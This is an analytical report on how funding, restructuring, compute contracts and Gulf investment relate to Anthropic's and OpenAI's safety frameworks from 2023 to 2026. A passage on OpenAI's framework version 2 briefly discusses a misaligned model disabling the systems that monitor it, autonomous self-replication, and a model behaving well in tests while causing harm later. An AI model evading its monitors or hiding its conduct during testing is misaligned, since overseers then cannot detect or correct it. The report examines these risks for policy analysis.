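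Anthropic's safety policy also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Safety policies rarely address whether a lab could afford to keep its promises. Anthropic gave no figures, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had enough cash or could cancel the contracts it had signed. Partners would keep their access to existing models during a pause in training, so the pause would not cut off the company's income.

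The policy also required Anthropic's contracts with distributors to bind them to the same or similar safety measures, which mattered because Amazon was about to offer Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Amazon's investment, the largest in Anthropic's history, arrived in the same week as the company's strictest promise. The two sides must have been negotiating while staff were finishing the policy, and there is no sign that the money weakened it. But the promise constrained Anthropic little at the time because the company had no ASL-3 model, although it thought that the policy could start to bind within a year or two.

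The board could change the policy after consulting the LTBT, as it still can, and Anthropic promised to publish each change before acting on it. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after talking to governments. An ordinary rival's carelessness would not justify loosening them. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out measuring its models against other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

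Another clause let Anthropic change the policy when it would be most tempted to. If a model set off a warning and Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new test, update the policy and continue training. That is sensible when the test really is bad, but the policy had nothing like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for new rules.

### OpenAI's board removes Altman and he returns

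In 2019 OpenAI told investors that it was focusing on research, "not commercial products." But by late 2023 it had released ChatGPT, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The nonprofit's board still had the control that the 2019 documents gave it.

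On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman then resigned. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote to reverse the dismissal.

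Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees could still put pressure on the board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and held rights to its technology, and within three days of Altman's dismissal it had offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Investors pressed for Altman's return. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

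Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and two new members joined the fourth, Adam D'Angelo. GeekWire reported that evidence at the Musk trial showed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other Microsoft executives had given their views on who should sit on the new board. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

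The board could have held out. Helen Toner, a director, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, and the Charter's duty to humanity arguably supports that reading. But the directors would then have controlled a company with few staff, while its former staff built the same models at Microsoft. Pfeffer and Salancik's account of dependence explains these five days better than the formal allocation of votes does. The staff were the decisive resource, and their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could pay them and had the computers they needed.

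It is harder to tell how much the share sale mattered. Employees would have lost money if OpenAI fell apart, but many were also loyal to Altman, and the board gave them almost no explanation for its decision. Each of these would have been a reason to sign the letter. The dispute was also not about a particular safety promise. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, had spent months gathering evidence about Altman's conduct before the dismissal, The Next Web reports from his testimony. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Tech Brew reports that the law firm did not produce a written report.

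### The first Preparedness Framework

Less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a beta version of its own safety framework. It had already pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling much more capable AI. The framework covered nearer-term risks in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards.

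OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a rule for release: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." A model that could give someone with basic biology training real help in making a weapon would score high before safeguards. OpenAI could release it only if safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted users, lowered the score to medium. The company could keep developing a model that still scored high, but a model that still scored critical had to be brought down to high before any work to make it more capable.

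OpenAI would test its models whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which was more often than Anthropic would. But it presented a pause as "the last resort" and did not promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford one. The framework mentioned commercial pressure in one place, where OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year that might "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture".

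Altman, or someone he named, would make the final decisions. The company's leaders appointed the Safety Advisory Group and could act without it, but the board could reverse their decisions. On paper this was a serious check, though the previous board had just tried to remove Altman and failed. The same process governed revisions of the framework, which OpenAI called a "living document". Whoever proposed a change had to set out the evidence for and against it. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to publish changes before they took effect.

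Both labs were under political pressure to do more on safety when they wrote these documents. They had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI described its framework as one way of meeting them. The first frameworks therefore appeared when investors were eager, governments were asking for promises, and no model was close enough to the thresholds for the promises to require much of the labs.

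### October 2024

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, NVIDIA and SoftBank took part. According to Reuters and other outlets, the deal gave OpenAI two years to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit no longer controlled, and to remove the cap on investors' returns. If it failed, investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price. The New York Times reported instead that the investment would convert into debt. Under either account, OpenAI could owe investors billions of dollars if it kept its existing structure, and it reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

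In 2019, investors agreed to give up any claim that conflicted with the Charter. Five years later, they could impose a financial penalty on OpenAI for keeping the governance structure that gave the Charter its force. This is much stronger evidence of investor influence than two announcements falling close together, because the financing terms specified the change investors wanted and set a deadline for it. However, that change was to the company's governance, and no reported term concerned the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders also wanted a simpler structure, since it would make later funding rounds easier. OpenAI also reportedly asked its new investors not to fund several rivals, including Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to help a careful rival finish first.

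Anthropic replaced its own policy on 15 October, and much of the new version seems to draw on a year of running tests. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left some standard techniques out of other tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to give the promised sixfold margin. It now allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had rushed its staff. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could measure it with confidence.

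Other changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed autonomous replication from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint that called for more tests. But it added a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher or greatly speed up AI progress. It also committed Anthropic to a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures, and to deleting a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately in any other way. One would expect this mixture if the company was mostly learning.

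Two changes fit that explanation less well. The first was a footnote about competitors. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed "a serious risk for the world", Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act. In 2023 the exception had required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, but now a competitor with weaker safeguards might be enough. When Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026, it described the earlier version as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overlooks this footnote.

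Second, Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It still said that it would stop training if its security fell short, and that it would rehearse such a pause and "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about it, but it no longer mentioned money. The change log, which lists what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, includes neither this deletion nor the competitor clause. Five weeks after the new version was published, Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion. Anthropic has not explained the deletion, and may have made it simply because the new version was less detailed throughout. The deleted sentence was the only one in either lab's framework that tied a safety promise to the lab's finances, and the promise had not been tested.

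## 2025: OpenAI's Stargate financing, its revised framework and its restructuring

If press reports about OpenAI's October 2024 funding round were right, the company entered 2025 with less than two years to change its structure or face a penalty. It also needed much more money, because it was planning to build data centres on a scale no AI lab had attempted.

### Stargate and the SoftBank round

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced a new company to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The company intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, according to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). It did not commit to the $500 billion. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The company aimed to build 10 gigawatts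 of capacity by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025). In September the partners announced five more American sites. As both a shareholder in Stargate and its customer, OpenAI needed cash to invest at the start and revenue to pay for the capacity later.

On 31 March SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank planned to bring in other investors for $10 billion of that. The first $10 billion was due in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the December payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit company "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, and only $10 billion if it did not.

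An economic waterfall is the set of rules that determines who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. For OpenAI, these rules meant the profit caps. Keeping them could cost the company as much as $20 billion, half of the round. Journalists had disagreed about the penalty in the October 2024 deal, but this time the investor published the condition.

The condition concerned claims on profits, and the published terms don't mention board seats, vetoes, safety policy or the release of models. Once OpenAI met the condition, investors could convert their rights into preferred shares, which would repay their original investment before ordinary shareholders received anything if the company were sold or wound up. SoftBank expected to borrow most of its April payment from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. Because SoftBank was the borrower, the banks would have no direct claim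 on OpenAI.

SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, two months after OpenAI restructured, and then held about 11% of OpenAI, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors put in $11 billion, bringing the round to $41 billion, TechInformed reports.

### The second version of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, two weeks after it signed the SoftBank deal and just before it released its o3 model. OpenAI said it revised the framework because stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, more frequent releases called for faster tests, more labs were building advanced models, and it had learned from a year of experience. None of these reasons is financial, although releasing models more often is also a business decision.

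As late as 7 February, OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule from the 2023 beta framework that it could release a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below. Version 2 of the framework has no medium level and allows OpenAI to release a model with a High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

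Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously refusing to release anything above medium risk. Their description overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards. Under both versions of the framework, OpenAI could sell a model capable of helping a novice make a weapon if it judged the safeguards good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new wording a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, but also "not a functional change".

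OpenAI changed how it judges safeguards. Under the beta, it would repeat its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will usually fail such a test, but a determined user may still find a way around the refusals. OpenAI now calls the old method "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately, for example by asking experts to break it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed this change but objected that OpenAI never specified how much assurance would be enough. The release rule is best classed as kept, since OpenAI improved the test even though it made the standard vaguer.

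Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lowered the threshold for Critical capability in cybersecurity and raised it in biology. In the beta, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2 it need only do so in many well-protected critical systems, so the strictest duties apply sooner. In biology, a model that could help anyone make a known weapon was Critical in the beta. In version 2 it is only High, unless it can also help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process by itself.

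OpenAI also narrowed the Critical level for AI research. In the beta, a model was Critical if it could do such research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace a new generation of models would arrive about every four weeks, so Mowshowitz calculated that OpenAI could be three generations further on before the second condition was met. A model could also be Critical in the beta if it could survive and copy itself without help. In version 2, that ability is a subject for research and has no threshold.

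If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. In April 2025 it had not specified any. This pause commitment is clearer than the beta's, which let development continue once safeguards had lowered the score to high. But OpenAI can end the pause by writing a standard, and it alone decides how demanding the standard is. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so when Astra reached that level in 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by two advocacy groups.

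The beta version of the framework treated persuasion as a risk on the same level as cyberattacks. A model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" would have scored high, and OpenAI could not have released it without effective safeguards. Version 2 covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. OpenAI now bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigates misuse after release, but these rules constrain it less than a test that could block a release.

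Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI should have removed persuasion from its framework. Mowshowitz argued that harm from persuasion could be impossible to remedy because the people affected would no longer want to remedy it. Stein-Perlman thought the removal was right, and a safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Mowshowitz pointed out that the other labs' frameworks did not cover persuasion, so competition is another possible explanation.

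A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. The beta framework had one sentence about this danger, which required "dependable evidence" that a model with Critical abilities would not begin a catastrophic task without instructions. Under version 2, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own behaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because a model with strong hacking skills might disable the systems that monitor it.

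OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe by showing that it cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it has good values or reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or that it lacks the access to do damage. One of these arguments can be enough for each known route to severe harm. Stein-Perlman considered this much better than the beta's single sentence but thought some of the evidence was weak. A model might behave well in every test and cause harm only on rare occasions afterwards. He also noted that only cyber capabilities clearly trigger the new duty, so it might not apply to a model that greatly speeds up AI research. Even so, OpenAI strengthened its framework here, which none of the five outcomes describes.

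Version 2 of the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. The beta had no such clause. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a model. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

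Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's revised framework covers Critical capabilities, but it allows the company to adjust its safeguards, not drop them. Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) about adjusting its requirements, but left out the next one, which gives the conditions for doing so. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stein-Perlman approved of the clause because OpenAI would have to admit to using it, though he did not trust the company to stay more careful than its rival.

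The conditions slow a race to the bottom but do not stop it, because OpenAI could weaken its safeguards each time a reckless rival did, as long as it stayed slightly more careful. Mowshowitz also worried that two labs could each accuse the other of being reckless, and suggested that a trusted outsider make the comparison. Under a less noticed passage in version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the risk from rivals' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The passage does not require OpenAI to tell the public when a rival's model has influenced the decision.

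OpenAI made several smaller changes too.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute has more than doubled | Only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Narrowed |
| Tests of models given extra training for misuse | For each area of risk | Where attackers could do such training, for example if OpenAI releases the weights | Narrowed |
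| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outsiders will test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and they are available | Softer duty |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards | Softer duty |
| Unforeseen dangers | A risk category of their own | No category, but OpenAI reviews its list periodically | Softer duty |
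| AI agents used only inside OpenAI | Release rule covers external use | Framework covers agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones | Strengthened |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," objecting to the reduced testing of models with extra training, although he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework. The list of key changes in version 2 omits the weaker promise on outside checks and the end of testing at each doubling of compute. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI had ignored its earlier promises on audits and on extra training, and called the new wording on outside checks "weaker but more honest". If he is right, OpenAI had stopped keeping these promises before it removed them, so we can learn little about its reasons from the date of the revision. The loss of the safety drills is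 small but relevant, because they might have tested how OpenAI held up under business pressure.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that labs might play down risks just as their models came close to posing them, as time inconsistency would predict. The timing fits her concern, since OpenAI said in version 2 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. But OpenAI also tightened some duties that were about to apply, including those on misalignment, which time inconsistency does not explain. Mowshowitz judged the revision a step backwards on balance. He objected more fundamentally that OpenAI's leadership could still overrule its advisers and rewrite the document, as it could under the beta.

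### The October restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, with a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work and no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

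The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder now owns the same kind of ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received all further profit once every investor had reached their cap. With 26% of the stock, it now gets about 26 cents of each dollar the company gains in value, plus whatever the extra shares bring. It therefore gave up most of the gains from an extraordinary success in return for a stake it could start selling now. Its stock was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI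 Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring a major loss for the public but acknowledged that the Foundation could begin spending sooner.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That is about six times the size of the SoftBank round. OpenAI also made large chip and data-centre deals with Oracle, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon that autumn. These deals made OpenAI less dependent on any one supplier, but they also committed it to spending far more. This made it harder for OpenAI to pause, though how much harder depends on how much of the capacity it must pay for even if it doesn't use it.

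### What the attorneys general required

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and must ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors of other public benefit corporations balance those interests against others. If a dangerous model were ready for sale, OpenAI's directors could not legally cite a compute bill or a funding round as a reason to release it. This is a stronger legal protection than anything in the Preparedness Framework.

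The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or stop a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Delaware obtained similar terms and required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least one other director who is not on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that role in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the company published.

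OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework alone, but it needs California's written consent to end this agreement, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The agreement does not fix the framework's thresholds. OpenAI must notify the state before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it raises a threshold. The committee also has a right to approve the company's actions on safety, which might include raising a threshold. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

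Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is some evidence against Weissman's claim, but OpenAI has not disclosed which releases it delayed, for how long, or whether the delays came before or after the restructuring.

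The committee's independence is also open to question. At the time of the restructuring, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Without such staff, part-time directors would have to rely largely on the company for information about its models.

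### The mission statement in tax filings

OpenAI also changed the description of its mission in its US tax filings. In its filing for 2023, it described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it removed the word "safely" and the passage about financial return, and said only that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

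OpenAI says its mission has not changed. It had used the shorter wording elsewhere for years, including in the Charter, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework opens with it. The restructuring did not change the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which contains the legal mission. Delaware still describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The new wording in the tax filings is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's legal duties changed. The ban on considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, which OpenAI accepted in October 2025, matters more.

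### The funding condition and the framework

OpenAI restructured under a written funding condition that named a sum and a deadline. The condition was not the only cause, since OpenAI's leaders already wanted a restructuring and had proposed one three months before SoftBank set the condition. But it made abandoning the plan very expensive. SoftBank's condition required less than investors had reportedly sought in October 2024, when they wanted the deal to depend on ending the nonprofit's control. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control, so the attorneys general prevailed on this point without costing OpenAI the funding.

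No comparable document is known for the Preparedness Framework. SoftBank's published terms do not mention the framework, and the critics who blamed revenue or competition for its revision did not cite a contract. The case that financing weakened the framework therefore rests on timing and incentives. The competitor clause and the removal of persuasion fit this case best, but both changes would also have helped a well-funded lab keep up with its rivals.

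## 2025 and 2026: what labs gave for electricity, sites and Gulf money

A lab that has raised the money for a data centre still has to find a site with enough electricity. In 2025 and 2026 labs got around the shortage by burning gas on site, renting a rival's machines and building in the Persian Gulf. No lab is known to have changed its safety framework in return for energy or a site. Anthropic did change its position on accepting Gulf investment, and its chief executive told staff that the reason was money. OpenAI began asking for lighter regulation, but its need for energy explains little of that change.

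### The electricity bottleneck

Elon Musk's lab xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It has more than 300 megawatts of capacity for over 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, roughly what an electric room heater uses. Newer sites are larger. A 1-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. In July 2025 Anthropic forecast that training a single leading model would require a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028.

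Before connecting a customer of that size, a utility has to study the effect on the rest of the grid, and it may have to build substations, transmission lines or power plants. New power plants also have to wait for grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. A data centre can be built much faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first two buildings of OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts of capacity, needed about a year and a half and cost $7.6 billion. A lab that waits for the grid may therefore have billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle.

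A company can install gas turbines beside the data centre and run them until the grid connection is ready. They work much like jet engines, except that the burning gas drives a generator. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started running Colossus 1 in June 2024 and installed 35 turbines there without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). It applied for permits only after about six months of operation, and the turbines had no controls for smog-forming pollution, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

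Whether xAI had broken the rules was disputed. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reports that the county health department said temporary turbines did not need a permit, and that xAI's were supposed to run only until the local utility could supply the site. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such turbines do need permits and repeated this in January 2026, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

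In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, with equipment to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. The department said xAI had met every applicable rule, according to the Tri-State Defender. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the county had ignored the turbines the permit did not cover.

By then xAI was planning a second data centre, Colossus 2, with a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Between August and December 2025 xAI installed 27 turbines there and began running them without a permit, according to the complaint in Earthjustice's *NAACP sues xAI for Clean Air Act violations*. Mississippi issued a permit on 10 March 2026. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, said that xAI planned to run 41 turbines and that the state had held the public hearing on Election Day, nearly three hours away from the people affected.

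xAI met federal officials before receiving each permit. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that xAI officials met the head of the EPA just over a month before the Memphis decision, and that one discussed the Southaven project at the White House a week before Mississippi's decision. The meetings are weak evidence of federal influence, since county and state officials made the decisions and xAI's applications were already in progress.

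xAI accepted the risk of lawsuits in return for speed, and the people living nearby got the pollution. Nothing in the dispute concerned how xAI tests its models. It does show how xAI acted when a rule, at least as the EPA read it, would have delayed a valuable project. A pause commitment would put a lab in a similar position, with no outside regulator to enforce it.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

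Anthropic became a customer of the Memphis site in May 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI and agreed to provide all of Colossus 1 within the month. Anthropic had run short of compute and had annoyed customers by limiting their use of Claude. Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized 80-fold rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

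SpaceX disclosed the price when it filed to go public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. That comes to nearly $45 billion, the figure in Bloomberg's headline (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. On the disclosed terms, Anthropic is therefore committed to about $3.75 billion at any time, which binds it much less than a $45 billion debt would.

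The notice clause would help Anthropic through a long pause but not a short one. If it withdrew a product for three months, it would still owe the full fee, then lose the machines just as it needed them again. If it paused for a year, it could avoid about three quarters of that year's fee. This contract is only part of what Anthropic has signed. Its prospectus disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

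SpaceX can also use the clause. It owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and it could take back the capacity at three months' notice, perhaps during a dispute or when xAI needed the chips. Anthropic's other suppliers make that threat less serious. The arrangement also puts Claude's weights on a rival's premises, where Anthropic still has to protect them. The terms SpaceX disclosed cover price, capacity and notice, and no known term concerns the RSP.

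### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first Stargate site outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. NVIDIA would supply the chips, Cisco would provide network security, and SoftBank would also take part, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The campus falls under a technology agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

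The governments made the largest concessions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, and in return it got access to advanced American chips (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The American government later approved the first exports, worth several billion dollars (Middle East AI News, *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*), and then authorised exports to G42 itself (Hit 96.7, *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Epoch AI infers from reports of these agreements that G42 or Oracle can buy 100,000 of the best NVIDIA chips a year. If so, Washington has considerable control over how fast the site grows.

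OpenAI agreed to help the UAE use its tools in government, health care, education and other sectors, and to make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values", and at the programme's launch OpenAI said it wanted to give countries an alternative to authoritarian AI. The first partner, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. The partnership strained OpenAI's stated principle, but it didn't reverse an earlier refusal, since the Emirati fund MGX was already a shareholder in Stargate.

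The Gulf's advantage in electricity has limits. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). It is also near an air base that hosts American troops. After war with Iran began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are considering spreading the later phases around the country and putting some buildings underground, people familiar with the plans told Reuters. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete in December 2026.

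The relationship has since grown beyond one site. In November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One was with Mubadala, a state investment fund, on using AI to analyse investments, and another was a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to sell OpenAI's models in the UAE (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing taking part in OpenAI's next financing round, which could raise $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Abu Dhabi's state companies and funds could then be OpenAI's host, customer and investor at once, which would make their requests harder to refuse.

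The site's most direct connection to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is security. Running a model in a local data centre means keeping its weights there, so OpenAI must protect them from theft in another country. It has not announced any change to the framework to make this easier.

### Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment

Anthropic had been more reluctant to take Gulf money. In March 2024, when FTX's administrators were selling their Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. Later that year, Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived, partly to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states.

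In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged this would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money.

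Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan to seek Gulf investment an about-face, which is slightly too strong because the earlier refusal concerned Saudi Arabia and the new plan concerned two other countries. Kurko also mentions that a UAE firm had bought a stake in Anthropic through the FTX sale, but Anthropic was not the seller. Even so, Amodei himself presented the plan as a compromise of principle, made because Anthropic needed capital.

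Amodei's message is the most direct evidence so far that a need for money changed what a lab was willing to do. He was writing to colleagues, so he had less reason to flatter the company than in a public announcement, though he did have to persuade them. The message also supports the competition explanation. Amodei wrote that other companies were getting ahead by taking Gulf money and that, without an agreement that none of them would take it, "we're now stuck with it as an individual company."

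Amodei set the limit that the investments would be "purely financial" and give the investors no leverage over the company. But he doubted that this would hold completely, because a fund that might invest in the next round has some "soft power" even without a vote. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to more.

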